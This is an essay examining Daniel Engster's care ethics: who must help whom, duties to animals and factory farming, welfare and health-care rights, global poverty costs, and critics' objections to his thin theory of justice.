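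Engster's order settles who should help when the possible helpers have different relationships to the person in need. If the child's father is at home and has food, he should feed her. But if three neighbours are equally close to her, the order doesn't determine which of them should. Chadha-Sridhar suggests that among strangers, the person best placed to help should help, so if two people find someone bleeding and one is a doctor, the doctor has the stronger duty. She doesn't extend this to families, where who must act depends on the relationship.

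When nobody is better placed, she says, the neighbours have only a general duty, which doesn't become a specific duty to provide care until the problem of allocation is solved. This seems too lenient, because they could all wait blamelessly while the child starved. Engster can give a stricter answer, because on his account a person in need calls on *anyone* capable of helping. The child's claim therefore holds against each neighbour until somebody meets it. A neighbour who wants to leave it to the others must at least find out whether they are helping. If he can't, he should bring her food himself, since it is better for her to get three meals than none.

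In a famine, Luis can't ask a million other donors what they plan to give, so he needs charities or governments to coordinate them. Engster's order places him after the victims' families and compatriots, but it doesn't specify what share of the aid he owes.

### When the assigned carer fails

In Engster's view, giving each child to particular people is a way of carrying out a duty that everyone has. If those people fail, the others still have a residual duty to see that the child gets care. Suppose the hungry child's father drinks and often forgets to feed her. Neighbours who know this can't excuse themselves by saying that she is his responsibility. Promises are different, because if Luis promises to water Ana's plants and forgets, his neighbours haven't broken any promise.

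Chadha-Sridhar notes that the law already works in a similar way. When parents are incapable or abusive, legal responsibility passes to another person or to the state, which Engster sees as a caregiver of last resort. The neighbours may therefore have done enough once they have fed the child and told someone with the power to protect her. They also have to judge whether her father has failed. If they decide too quickly that he has, they may help to separate her from a parent who only needed money.

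Judging by effectiveness alone can also justify an unfair assignment. A daughter who has nursed her mother for three years will be better at it than her brother, who has never tried. If care should fall to whoever would do it best, she should keep doing it, and his lack of practice excuses him. The limit that protects long-term well-being helps her only once the work has seriously harmed her. Chadha-Sridhar's condition that grossly unjust assignments aren't binding would help her sooner, and Engster has good reason to adopt it.

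### The cat in the pond

Engster's order includes only humans. He says that if Ana passes a pond and sees a cat drowning, the moral thing to do, other things being equal, is to pull it out or hold out a stick for it to climb, but she has no duty to do so.

Engster thinks that sympathy for animals is morally compulsory. Animals need food, water and shelter as people do, and they seem to want to live and avoid pain. People who think it good to have their own needs met would be inconsistent if they denied that it is good for animals to have theirs met. He concludes that it is wrong to kill or maim a rabbit for no reason.

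Engster stops short of claiming a natural duty to care for animals because his principle covers only creatures that necessarily depend on human care, and cats in general can survive without people. He insists that his reason is not that animals do nothing for us.

This distinguishes sharply between the cat and the old man in the canal, even though both can usually look after themselves and need Ana's help only because they have fallen into the water. The old man has a claim because human beings can't grow up without human care. But the obvious reason for Ana to throw him a lifebuoy is that he is drowning, so it seems strange to base her duty on the care people need as children.

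The line would be harder to defend if Engster answered people like Martin by adopting a natural duty to meet need. Such a duty is owed to every being with the feature that makes it a proper object of moral concern. A common candidate for that feature is sentience, the ability to feel, which the cat has.

### Pets, farms and slaughter

People who make an animal dependent on them can't refuse to care for it without being inconsistent, and this *self-assumed duty* grows with the animal's dependence. Someone who keeps a cat in a city flat is wholly responsible for it, while a farmer may owe a barn cat only water on hot days and a warm place to sleep in winter. Some animals, such as cougars, usually make bad pets because captivity stops them from using their capabilities.

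Most people accept that we owe dogs care because we have made them dependent on us, and Engster applies the same reasoning to farm animals. In 2006 he wrote that more than eight billion chickens, 100 million pigs and 40 million cows passed through American factory farms each year. Nearly all the chickens lived in cages that gave each bird about six inches by eight, and as many as 70% of the pigs had pneumonia when they were slaughtered. Because people made these animals dependent and then denied them clean surroundings, movement and freedom from pain, Engster concludes that factory farming must be abolished.

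Engster assigns primary responsibility for farmed animals to the owners, managers and workers, secondary responsibility to consumers, and a more general responsibility to everyone whose society permits and subsidises the farming system. The argument fits the owners best. A shopper who buys a chicken breast hasn't made that bird dependent on her, though her money helps to pay for the next one. A vegetarian who lives in the same country has done even less, so her duty to campaign for a change in the law needs further support.

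Engster doesn't require veganism, because a farmer can keep hens for eggs or sheep for wool and treat them well. He also thinks that people who must eat meat to survive may do so. He finds slaughter harder to judge, because killing a healthy animal frustrates its desire to live, and raising one for slaughter may discourage people from caring about it. The philosopher Rita Manning's sister and brother-in-law named a pig they were raising, treated it as a pet and ate it, but never raised another. On the other side, Engster cites Polyface Farm in Virginia, where Joel Salatin lets chickens forage for insects and pigs root through compost, and kills his chickens and rabbits quickly. Few of these animals would have lived if nobody had wanted to eat them. Engster concludes that reasonable people can disagree about slaughter after a good life, but that until farms improve, people should avoid animal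 products or buy only from farmers who treat their animals well.

Engster's own argument seems to count more strongly against slaughter than he admits. He says we shouldn't create dependency "without being prepared to care for the creatures" we make dependent. Salatin's pig depends on him to survive, and he plans from the start to kill it. Salatin may not be able to afford to breed pigs and let them die of old age, but that looks like a reason not to breed them. The pig's good life doesn't cancel the duty either, since Engster holds that nobody owes a merely possible animal the benefit of existing.

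### The infant and the dog

When duties to people and animals conflict, Engster gives priority to people. Someone who can save either a human infant or the family dog from a burning house must save the infant, even if the infant has a severe mental impairment. Engster says that Singer and the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan would prefer a healthy adult dog to such an infant, because the dog is more self-conscious.

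Singer and Regan treat the infant as a marginal case. Engster thinks they are looking at the wrong thing, since she makes the same kind of claim on other people as everyone else, and he treats her as a paradigm of the duty to care. This is a considerable strength of his theory, since people don't usually think a baby's claim to rescue depends on her intelligence.

Engster calls the view "blatantly speciesist" but denies that it resembles racism. A white child and a black child both need human care, and adults of any race can provide it, so race is irrelevant to the claim. This answers the comparison with racism, but his argument for drawing the line at species is weaker. He says at one point that we have special duties to human beings because we "specially depend upon human care", which animals generally can't provide. But the impaired infant can't provide it either, and if that inability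 doesn't weaken her claim to care, it can't be the reason for excluding the dog.

He therefore has to rely on his other reason, that human beings necessarily depend on human care and animals don't. But he also says that people have bred cows, pigs, chickens and sheep for dependency over many generations, and that most of these animals would die in the wild. A stray hen seems to need human care about as much as a lost child does. Engster would say that this dependency creates only a self-assumed duty, because people caused it. But the breeders are long dead, and the person who finds the hen may never have kept one and so may not have assumed any duty to care for it.

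The priority for humans also needs a limit. Engster says that self-assumed duties to animals can't override the natural duty to people in need. If those people include distant strangers, Luis should send the price of his dog's food to the famine appeal and let the dog go hungry. Engster surely doesn't mean this, since he defends keeping pets. The dog's claim must outrank at least some claims of distant strangers, but Engster's order doesn't allow for this.

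### People who don't exist yet

Engster mentions potential creatures only in a note on farm animals. He says that such creatures can't desire to exist, so nobody has a duty to create them. By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to have children. But the case of a girl who will be born in 2090 near a leaking waste dump is different, because she will exist and will need clean water.

Engster's general principle seems to include a person born decades from now near a waste dump, since she will depend on human care as everyone does. But she can't yet claim anything from the people who could seal the dump, and Engster's definition of care covers only direct help, which is a strained description of work done decades before her birth. His argument about animals fits her case better. If people bury the waste now, they create a need that they can recognise as worth meeting, and they contradict themselves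 if they refuse to meet it. That would give them a duty to seal the dump, but not a duty to save money for descendants who may just be poorer than they are.

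## What governments and economies would have to provide

One person can't seal a leaking waste dump, and many smaller duties also go unmet when nobody organises them. The hungry child's three neighbours may each wait for the others to help, and a widower who falls ill may have no neighbours who know him. Gheaus reports that in *The Heart of Justice* Engster asks individuals to care for others directly where they can. Because their efforts will always miss some people, he also asks governments to organise care so that it reaches everyone who needs it.

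On this account, governments carry out a duty that their citizens already have. Ana owes the widower care even if she never learns his name, and paying tax toward a home-care service is one way to provide it. The service also keeps her share small. Without it, whoever happened to live next door would have to provide all his care or leave him without it.

In 2004 Engster expected the state to help carers more often than it replaced them. He compared the state to a doula, who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after her baby, an image he took from Kittay's work on supporting carers. If Luis's daughter is ill for a month, the state would pay him to stay at home with her. It would find her a new home only if he died and no relative could take her in, which is roughly what Engster means by a caregiver of last resort. The comparison also helps explain the word "directly" in his definition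 of care. A government that sends Luis money enables him to care for his daughter but doesn't care for her directly.

Some care theorists would object that turning care into law distorts it. Engster answers that people may do so little for strangers partly because no institutions encourage or coordinate their help. A woman who expects to take paid leave for her own mother one day may not mind covering for a colleague who takes it now. He admits that this is speculation.

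### Investing in children

A popular argument for government subsidies for care is that everyone benefits when children grow up to be capable adults. In a liberal version of this argument, Teles (2023) argues in *Egalitarian Pluralism* that a free society needs citizens who can live in one, and that the whole country should share the cost of raising and educating them because markets supply too little of the work that families and schools do.

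Alstott points out in *Don't Accept Injustice* that if care is only a means to other people's welfare, those people may ask for the best return on their money. On that view, the state should concentrate its subsidies on parents whose children are likely to benefit others, give nothing to the rest, and perhaps even tax the parents of delinquents and seriously ill children.

Engster's argument from consistency doesn't have this result, because a child who will never work makes the same claim on other people as any other child. His 2004 argument was more likely to lead to it, since it relied partly on society's need for competent adults. He drew up his list of rights in that article, so his later argument from consistency supports the list better than his original argument did.

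### The rights

The list begins with children and the people who look after dependents. Engster proposes that:

- parents of a new baby get a period of leave from work and a subsidy for looking after it;
- for the first few years they also get a childcare subsidy, which they may spend on daycare or keep as payment for doing the work themselves;
- children get free full-day preschool, followed by schooling good enough to develop the full range of human capabilities;
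- people who care for someone elderly, sick or disabled get leave and subsidies too;
- anyone who would otherwise have nobody to care for them gets a place in a group home.

Voters would decide the length of the leave and the size of the subsidies, provided these were enough for a decent level of care. Engster wanted to protect carers as well as the people they look after, so that carers could still pursue their own goals.

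Much of this already existed in France, as the economist Nancy Folbre had described. A woman there who had worked for at least ten months could take sixteen weeks of well-subsidised maternity leave, and publicly funded "maternal schools" took children from three to five. The American law of 1993 offered up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave and exempted employers with fewer than fifty workers.

Engster also includes civil liberties, such as freedom of speech and religion and protection from arbitrary arrest and discrimination. He adds guarantees of health insurance, housing, heating and food, because people who are ill or destitute can't do much with their freedom. He would also make some provision for groups that want bilingual schooling or lessons about their own culture.

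Engster thinks a duty to care requires a free press because political rights protect people's bodies and let them pursue what they think good, but the connection isn't obvious. A newspaper that can report beatings in a nursing home helps the residents. The case for a magazine that prints rude cartoons of the president is weaker, at least if the only test is whether people's needs are met and their capabilities developed. Engster could reply that censorship harms reason and imagination, though a little censorship might not harm them much.

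The remaining rights allow every adult to take an equal part in politics, so that people can point out needs the government has missed and help settle questions such as the length of parental leave. A majority may decide how to meet the rights on the list but not whether to meet them. Parliament could choose between running nurseries and giving parents vouchers, for example, but it couldn't abolish help with childcare. By 2007, however, Engster had made his theory neutral about democracy.

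No country can afford unlimited childcare or medicine. On this point Engster follows Nussbaum, who says societies should get as close to her threshold as their means allow and regard it as a tragedy when someone is left below it. This is a sensible aim for a poor country, but it won't help a health minister choose between two patients when there is only enough money to treat one.

### The official behind the desk

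Engster adds that the people an economic help programme serves should help design and run it, and that its staff should have enough freedom to respond to each person individually.

The rule about participation draws on Julie White, one of Noddings's critics. White thinks that in many welfare programmes, experts decide what poor people need and hand it out without learning much about them, which is paternalistic and tends to make recipients suspicious. There are many ways to house people, and Engster wants the local community to decide which would suit it.

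The rule about staff comes from Noddings. In her later work she argued that social workers should be able to adjust amounts, deadlines and eligibility requirements within limits, and that mandatory sentencing laws wrongly take discretion away from judges.

In *A Public Ethics of Care for Policy Implementation*, Engster (2020) developed this rule into an account of how officials should behave. Liberal democracies have generally wanted bureaucrats to apply the law mechanically and impartially so that elected representatives stay in charge, an ideal associated with the sociologist Max Weber. Engster argues that this is impossible because, as the political scientist Michael Lipsky observed, social workers, police officers and municipal judges always have to decide which rules apply to which people, and how.

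Suppose a man renews his housing benefit three weeks late because he has been in hospital. The regulations excuse lateness for "good cause", but the official tells him that illness doesn't count and that she is just following the rules. She is following one interpretation of them and refusing to take responsibility for it. Engster calls such impersonal administration "dominating". He wants officials to treat claimants as persons and work out with them how the law fits their circumstances. Agencies could encourage this by changing their culture and promotion criteria.

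One worry is that officials will be more flexible with people they like. A polite man with a good story may get his three weeks excused, while a surly man with the same hospital record does not. Engster can answer that officials already have this discretion, so they should use it attentively. But legislators can also reduce that discretion, for instance by listing hospital stays as good cause, which would help the surly man more than a change in office culture would.

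According to Brown Coverdale's review of *Care Ethics and Political Theory*, Virginia Held thinks legal and political institutions should rely mainly on theories of justice, while the ethics of care should guide the wider society. Engster partly disagrees. In his paper *Care and Justice*, he says care can support a theory of justice for every area of social life but isn't necessarily the best guide when parties are in stark conflict. If two families need the only vacant council flat, a housing officer may understand both families perfectly and still need a rule for choosing between them.

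### Jobs that leave room for care

According to Gheaus, Engster's economic theory starts from the observation that people work largely in order to care for themselves and their dependents. He concludes that the first virtue of an economic system is to enable everyone to give care. A caring government would therefore have four economic aims:

1. enough productivity and prosperity for all people to meet their biological and developmental needs;
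2. a distribution fair enough that resources actually go toward those needs;
3. individual responsibility, so that everyone who is able contributes;
4. support for care services and for the caring that people do themselves.

Engster derives several principles from these aims. Everyone should have access to work that pays enough for them to look after themselves and their dependents. Jobs shouldn't systematically interfere with workers' ability to care, and businesses shouldn't put workers in unreasonable danger. Governments should make sure there are enough caring services, and provide them to people who can't work.

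A minimum wage isn't enough to satisfy the principle about interference. A warehouse worker might earn enough for rent and food, but if his employer announces each day's shifts the night before, he can never arrange for someone to collect his daughter from school. His employer's scheduling makes it very hard for him to be a decent father.

The principle about pay leaves open who should make up the difference when an employer won't pay enough. A single mother of four who works in a shop needs far more than a childless colleague in the same job, but no shop would pay her four times as much. The government would presumably have to top up her wages or pay her a child allowance, which fits Engster's idea that the state's role is to help carers.

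These principles don't require any particular economic system. A market economy with decent wages and public nurseries could meet them, and a planned economy with food shortages would fail. Engster denies that care theory is especially close to Marxism. Gheaus disagrees, arguing that Marxists also start from people's needs and could probably develop an equally good account of a caring economy. They may both be right, since different economic systems might serve the same aims.

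### The welfare state in 2015

In *Justice, Care, and the Welfare State*, Engster turned from general principles to existing policies. Over fifty years, changes in work and the family and a growing elderly population had left those policies poorly suited to how people live. Engster preferred "nonideal" theory, which means starting from actual states and asking how to improve them, whereas many philosophers approach justice by describing an ideal society. In a review of the book, Maggie FitzGerald Murphy quotes him as writing that political philosophy "needs to be brought down to earth" and should pay more attention to data.

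The chapter on children covers family policy, a subject on which Engster had already published studies. One compared child poverty and family policies in eighteen wealthy Western democracies. He and Ramiro Gonzales had also proposed national training classes for parents. He discusses pensions and long-term care for old people. Powell (2016), in a review of the book, explains that Engster wants health services to move from curing people toward caring for them because more old people now live with chronic conditions.

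Engster's chapters on disability and poverty concern two groups that his earlier principles treated differently. Under those principles, people who can't work should get care services from the government, while those who can should get access to adequately paid jobs. Many disabled people belong to both groups at different times, or could work if an employer changed the hours or the building. An economy that offers only a job or a pension isn't enough for them, and Engster's aim of maintaining people's capabilities gives the state a reason to help with those changes.

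Engster deals only with North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, which he assumes are similar enough for the same policies to be just in all of them. FitzGerald Murphy isn't entirely convinced, because ideas about what caring means vary even between similar countries. Engster also sets aside racial and ethnic differences, which is awkward for a book that starts from actual conditions. In the United States, for example, race and poverty are closely connected, and a poverty programme could easily fail if its designers ignored this.

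### Why pay for medicine in particular

Many countries pay for medical treatment out of taxes but leave people to buy their own cars and televisions. The specialness thesis holds that health care deserves to be treated differently in this way. Rumbold (2017), in *On Engster's Care-Justification of the Specialness Thesis about Health Care*, takes his version from the philosopher Shlomi Segall. In this version, health care matters morally in a way that justifies distributing it separately from other goods, so a person's wealth shouldn't determine how much she gets. Other goods may be special too, and some may be more important.

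In the 1980s Norman Daniels defended the thesis by arguing that health care keeps people functioning normally and so protects their opportunities. Epidemiologists later found that the main causes of health inequalities lie outside the health care system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* explains. These "social determinants" include income, housing, working conditions and early childhood. If protecting people's health is the reason to fund hospitals, it is at least as good a reason to fund dry housing. Daniels accepted this and extended the thesis to everything that meets health needs.

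Engster tried a different defence in 2014. He agreed that medicine on average does little to save lives or restore health, but pointed out that doctors and nurses spend much of their time relieving pain, treating minor illnesses, and helping people with arthritis or diabetes to live as well as they can. People would still get hurt, fall ill and grow old in the healthiest society imaginable. Engster therefore based the case for public funding on the value of this everyday care. His reasons were that we have all depended on care, that it improves people's lives, and that we can often relieve someone's suffering without giving up much ourselves.

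Rumbold thinks this defence fails in the same way as Daniels's. The question was whether governments could do more about illness and disability by spending money on fixing bad housing and dangerous work instead. Nobody had denied that people would still need medicine after those improvements. Separating care from cure doesn't answer the question, because both respond to people falling ill or becoming disabled.

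He also finds the separation unclear. Engster sometimes seems to distinguish minor ailments from major ones, and sometimes treatments that ease a condition from treatments that restore health. But several treatments that each ease a condition might together restore the patient's health.

Rumbold also objects that Engster can't distinguish health care from ordinary pleasures. If health care is special because it improves people's quality of life, a good holiday or a day at the cricket should be special too.

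This seems unfair to Engster's theory as a whole. Cricket isn't on his list of basic needs and capabilities, and he thinks people owe each other only help the recipient can't reasonably do without. Food and housing meet that standard, but the thesis allows other goods to be special, and in 2004 Engster put health insurance alongside housing, heating and food.

The objection about social determinants is harder to answer. Suppose a city can afford either to repair two hundred damp flats, which would prevent many cases of asthma, or to provide physiotherapy for people recovering from strokes. Engster's aims include helping people to avoid pain as well as relieving it, so they support both options. If the repairs would prevent more suffering, his theory seems to favour them.

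Rumbold nevertheless thinks Engster was close to a better argument, because no amount of prevention helps someone who is already ill. He develops this argument in *Re-asserting the Specialness of Health Care* (2021), where he distinguishes *actual* health needs from *potential* ones. A man who works in a building with slippery steps has a potential need, since he may break his leg. Once he has broken it, he has an actual need and is less able to help himself. Rumbold argues that this inability gives other people a special duty to assist him, in addition to any duty to make the steps safer.

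This is very similar to Engster's condition that people have a claim to help with what they can't reasonably manage alone. The two theories also complement each other. Rumbold assumes that we have a general duty to assist people who face harm, and Engster's argument from consistency is meant to establish such a duty. Rumbold leaves open whether taxes or charity should pay for treatment, while Engster argues for involving governments because private efforts leave people out.

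Even so, the combined argument doesn't give health care priority over housing. A tenant who can't afford to leave a damp flat is also unable to help herself, and the damp may already have made her ill. Her government owes her a dry flat for much the same reason that it owes the stroke patient physiotherapy. Engster can justify public health care this way, but he can't show that its budget should come before every other basic need.

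### Judging a health service and limiting its costs

If care is the main reason for funding medicine, life expectancy is a poor measure of success. Powell reports that Engster would compare health systems by how easily people can get medical services, how good the chronic and proactive care is, and how much patients trust the system and are satisfied with it. A clinic that is easy to reach by phone and helps people with arthritis stay mobile could do well by this standard without lengthening anyone's life.

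Engster also suggests four ways to save money, which van Moorsel (2019) describes and criticises in *Justice, Care & Limits to Health Care*. Governments could spend less on acute hospital medicine, where Engster thinks many high-technology procedures add little. They could reduce the overuse of medical technology in general, and let nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants do more of the routine work. The fourth and most unusual proposal is "reverse means-testing", which would give public support to most people, rather than only the poorest as in ordinary means-testing. Only the richest, perhaps the top 10 or 20 percent of earners, would pay for part of their own health insurance.

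Van Moorsel objects most strongly to the cuts in acute medicine. Acute patients often have the worst injuries and illnesses, so spending less on them seems a strange recommendation from a care theorist. Engster would keep the treatments that have proved effective, but van Moorsel points out that he neither defines acute care nor says how to measure effectiveness. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. This measure would suit Engster badly, because making a dying patient comfortable for two days adds almost nothing to the total.

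Reverse means-testing fits Engster's theory better. Martin, who pays for everything, can buy his own insurance, so other taxpayers don't owe it to him. This needn't conflict with the specialness thesis, as long as he gets the same treatment as everyone else when he falls ill. But rich people who pay both taxes and premiums may stop voting for the public system.

Letting nurses do more routine work may be reasonable, but van Moorsel imagines extending the idea to friends and relatives at home. That could save a good deal of public money by returning the work to wives and daughters. Engster's 2004 rights would at least entitle them to a subsidy and leave from work, so a government that followed his whole programme would save less than it expected.

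### Enough care or equal care

Gheaus, who bases the right to care on need alone, favours distributing care equally. She says Engster never directly discusses how a society should distribute care but implicitly accepts *sufficiency*, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Other writers hold that people should be equally cared for, and she thinks this view fits his theory better because he agrees that nobody earns a larger share by merit.

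Equal care would have to mean meeting different people's needs equally well, not giving everyone the same number of hours. A man who needs help to eat, wash and turn over in bed requires far more care than a woman who needs a weekly injection.

Her conclusion doesn't follow from the premise about merit alone. That premise rules out giving people better care because they deserve it, but a government that gives everyone enough isn't doing that. Suppose a city runs two care homes. The residents of both are clean, well fed and free from pain, but in one home the staff also have an hour each afternoon to sit and talk. If the city has no reason for the difference, people in the other home can fairly complain that it treats its citizens unequally. Someone who thinks the duty to care stops at enough could accept equal treatment as a separate duty of governments. If the staff in both homes do the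 same work and some residents have more devoted children, the city hasn't wronged anyone.

What counts as enough can also rise with what other people have. Engster wants people to be able to function in society, and that takes more schooling where every job application is a long online form. So sufficiency may require a good deal of equality in education, even though Engster doesn't value equality for its own sake.

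The choice between the two views matters a great deal for carers. The philosopher Gina Schouten discusses a 2018 study based on Danish administrative data. For almost all of the thirty years it covered, Danish parents could take generous paid leave and keep their jobs. Women still faced an earnings penalty after having children, largely because they were more likely than men to choose work that suited family life. Schouten concludes that this kind of flexible support doesn't work, and argues that the state may legitimately use more coercive policies.

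Parents may spend Engster's childcare subsidy on daycare or keep it and stay at home. If the Danish pattern is a guide, mothers will stay at home more often than fathers and earn less for years afterwards. Such a mother may still have enough money, a decent job and a healthy child, so a government that aims only to ensure that people have enough has little reason to intervene. Engster says that caring for others shouldn't compromise the carer's own capabilities, which would help a woman who could no longer find work at all. He would need a further principle about sharing care fairly to help a woman who merely earns less than her husband because she did most of the caring.

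## Human rights across cultures and the dispute over thinness

Engster offers a *minimal theory*, which states the least that people owe everyone and leaves other values open. Every society needs care, so people who disagree about God, equality or the good life might still agree on a minimum based on that need. If he added a principle about sharing care fairly between women and men, anyone who thinks mothers belong at home would have a reason to reject the theory, and most other values he might add would cause the same problem. Several critics think he gave up too much to get broad agreement.

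### Why Engster keeps the theory thin

Engster's caution goes back to his criticism of Nussbaum. She hoped that her list of capabilities could win what John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", an agreement among people who otherwise see life very differently. Engster doubted this because he thought the list rested on a particular view of what it is to be fully human. People who believe that domination and conflict are essential to human well-being, or that there are essential differences between kinds of people, won't share that view.

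Engster had a similar complaint about Finnis, who left selfishness and cruelty off his list of goods because they aren't self-evidently good. Nietzsche had argued that they were self-evidently good among "more primitive men." Engster suspected, without siding with Nietzsche, that Finnis's goods seem self-evident mostly to people brought up in the Judeo-Christian tradition.

Engster tries not to rely on any account of human nature. He says we should foster people's health, imagination and other basic goods simply because people "almost always say they desire" them. He also leaves the list open so that people can add needs that nobody has yet put into words.

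In *The Heart of Justice*, Engster applies this approach across cultures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that care theory applies everywhere because all people are dependent, but that groups can practise care in different ways and under different political systems. By his standard, a grandmother, a pair of fathers or a village nursery can all raise a child well enough.

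Confucian ethics is a useful test because philosophers have often compared it with care ethics. Both treat relationships as fundamental, give special importance to parents and children, and expect people to do more for those close to them. Several writers have likened care to *ren*, the Confucian love of humanity. Others deny that care ethics and Confucianism are compatible, because Confucianism has traditionally subordinated women. Ranjoo Seodu Herr finds the conflict in *li*, the formal standards of ritual, which she thinks a feminist ethic of care must resist.

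Engster's thin theory can avoid some of these cultural disagreements. A Confucian and a feminist can agree that a girl with a fever needs medicine even if they disagree about gender roles.

People can agree about medicine and disagree about who is entitled to it. Every society cares for some of its members, but many have fed sons better than daughters or let slaves die of illnesses their owners would have had treated. People in these societies knew what care was. So the fact that everyone practises care doesn't show that everyone accepts a duty to care for whoever needs it.

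Engster needs his argument from consistency here. An aristocrat can escape that argument by accepting that he would have had no claim on the manor if he had been born in a cottage. Many aristocrats probably believed this, so Engster can't assume that every culture already agrees with him.

### Caring human rights

Engster turns the duty to care into what are sometimes called "caring" human rights. Suppose a girl lives in a remote district where the only clinic has closed. According to the encyclopedia, Engster gives her government the first responsibility for her care. He thinks other countries should help, within reasonable limits, when a government neglects or abuses its people.

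This follows his general order of duties, in which distant strangers come last, and for the same reason. Amina's government can tax the country, train nurses and find out which roads flood. If it doesn't, the reason for leaving her care to the government no longer holds, much as with a father who drinks and forgets to feed his daughter.

A government may fail Amina because it doesn't want to reopen the clinic or because it can't. The second case is common, and governments in that position mainly need money. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) reports Hoy and Sumner's finding that countries with a national income below about $2,000 a person can't end extreme poverty by themselves, even if they tax away half of what their citizens have above $10 a day.

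A government that starves a region on purpose is a harder case. Engster thinks other countries have a stronger duty to send humanitarian help than to send soldiers, because of the risk of physical harm. This fits the limits on what he asks of individuals. But if the government also turns back food lorries, the help may not reach anyone, and the theory then gives much less guidance. Other countries could at least take in the people who escape.

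Engster also wants aid to enable people to care for themselves and their families. In 2004 he borrowed from Finnis the principle of *subsidiarity*, that individuals and local organisations should take responsibility for their own good whenever they can. An agency that paid local nurses to reopen Amina's clinic would therefore do better than one that flew in foreign doctors for a month. He also drew on the care theorist Fiona Robinson, who complained that aid often reaches people without changing who has power. She wanted organisations to work out their policies face to face with the people they serve.

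These preferences partly answer a familiar objection to human rights. *From Human Rights to a Politics of Care* describes critics who hold that human rights have helped reproduce colonial and racial power relations. Makau Mutua argued in a well-known article that human rights organisations cast people in the Global South as victims, those who abuse them as savages, and workers from the North as saviours. Feminist scholars have added that governments have used women's rights to justify wars and occupations.

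The theory gives outsiders a smaller role by preferring local nurses to foreign doctors, and food to soldiers. But someone has to decide which regimes count as neglectful, and powerful countries will probably make most of those decisions, perhaps badly or in their own interest. Still, a rule against all outside help would leave Amina without a clinic, though it would protect her government from interference.

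Legal scholars have since begun to connect care with human rights. *Reconceptualising socioeconomic rights* (2025) argues for applying care ethics to these rights, and points out that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed a shortage of care within and between countries.

### What it would cost

When Engster was developing his theory, the usual estimates of what a duty to everyone in the world would cost were fairly low. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, 2.7 billion people, 44% of the world's population, lived on less than $2 a day, and another 1% of the world's income would lift them all above that line. The UN Millennium Project estimated that rich countries could pay for its wider development goals by raising aid from 0.25% of their national income in 2003 to 0.54% in 2015.

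Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) give a more careful estimate in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* They define extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. About 8% of the world's population was this poor in 2024. If someone could find every poor household and pay it exactly what it lacked, it would cost only 0.08% of the world's income.

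Nobody can do this, because nobody knows what most poor households live on. National surveys typically reach between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Programmes therefore have to go by things an official can check, such as what a house is made of, which means they pay some people who aren't poor and underpay some who are. The researchers used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to find the cheapest payments that would work with such imperfect information. Extending the results to other countries, they estimate that cutting extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population would cost $304 billion a year. That is 0.28% of the world's income, or 0.47% of the income of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An earlier version that Sahoo and colleagues published in 2025, based on 23 countries, put the cost at roughly 0.3% of the world's income.

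Luis had no way to tell how many famine appeals he must answer. If he earns £30,000 and gives 0.47% of it, he pays £141 a year, slightly less than five donations of £30. This wouldn't seriously damage anyone's long-term well-being, so Engster's limits on the duty don't excuse rich countries from paying. The £141 is a rough measure of Luis's fair share, though it doesn't settle what he should do if most other people give nothing.

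The estimate covers less than Engster asks for. A family with $2.15 a day for each person may still live a day's walk from the nearest school or nurse. Using a newer poverty line of $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars, would raise the cost by 64%. The money would also have to be added to existing spending, because closing clinics to pay for cash transfers would make people poorer in other ways. The researchers expect that many governments could raise a meaningful part of the money at home but that most would need help from abroad, which is roughly how Engster proposes to divide responsibility.

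### A minimum or a rival

Care ethicists had good reason to welcome a theory with such broad reach. Reviewing the book for the feminist journal *Signs* in 2009, Maureen Sander-Staudt wrote that Engster's theory "represents a major advancement in care ethics literature". Virginia Held, who reviewed the book in 2008, has larger hopes for care in her own work. She wants it to lead states to cooperate instead of trying to dominate one another, and she looks to a growing network of caring organisations to solve problems that cross borders. Guaranteeing food, schooling and relief from pain would be only a first step towards these goals.

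Gheaus thinks Engster hasn't quite decided how much his theory is meant to do. In much of the book he presents it as a minimum that fits with many other values. On this view, people should accept care as the heart of justice whatever they think about freedom, democracy or equality, because nobody could enjoy these things without being kept alive and taught to function. But he sometimes describes care theory as an alternative to egalitarian, libertarian and communitarian theories.

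Gheaus thinks this makes the theory unstable. The less it requires, the more people can accept it, but a theory that almost everyone can accept gives them little reason to abandon the one they already hold. An egalitarian, for example, already believes that hungry children should eat, so if that is all Engster asks of her, she can agree with him and remain an egalitarian.

Engster can reply that his theory sets a minimum that others can add to. It then conflicts only with theories that would let people fall below that minimum. Strict libertarians hold such a theory, since they object to taxing one person to feed another, and Gheaus suspects that even the thinnest version of Engster's theory would be incompatible with theirs. Egalitarians can accept the minimum and add equality. Engster would have to stop calling his theory an alternative to theirs, but this seems a small loss. While hundreds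 of millions of people live in extreme poverty, meeting even this minimum would require large changes in what governments do.

Engster's argument that care is the *heart* of justice is less convincing. People need care before they can pursue other values, but that doesn't show that care is central to justice or that it should take priority whenever it conflicts with those values.

Suppose a poor country can afford either to reopen its clinics or to hold an honest election this year, but not both. If Engster says the clinics must come first, his theory is a rival to any theory that puts democracy first. If he says the government may choose the election, some people will fall below the minimum his theory sets. He would probably choose the clinics, at least until everyone has enough. That is defensible, but it means he doesn't leave every other value as open as he says. The instability Gheaus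 found therefore remains, though mainly in countries too poor to pay for both.

Gheaus would make the theory thicker by counting people's emotional needs and their needs to be treated fairly and recognised as equals. She accepts that fewer people would then endorse it, but thinks it would be more convincing as a theory of justice. Engster may have moved some way in her direction. Routledge, which publishes a newer book he edited, lists among his research interests relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly about how people treat one another and less about how much each of them has.

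### Women's political participation

Greenswag (2017), in *The Problem with "Caring" Human Rights*, argues that one of the missing values can't be left for others to add later. Engster describes his theory as "minimally feminist". According to Sander-Staudt, Engster acknowledges that the present division of caring puts women at a disadvantage and that women are often raised to put themselves last, but his theory is feminist only in trying to ensure that women and girls have their basic needs met and their capabilities developed. Greenswag objects that women can't overcome the exploitation of their caring work unless they take a full and equal part in politics, and that caring human rights do not address this.

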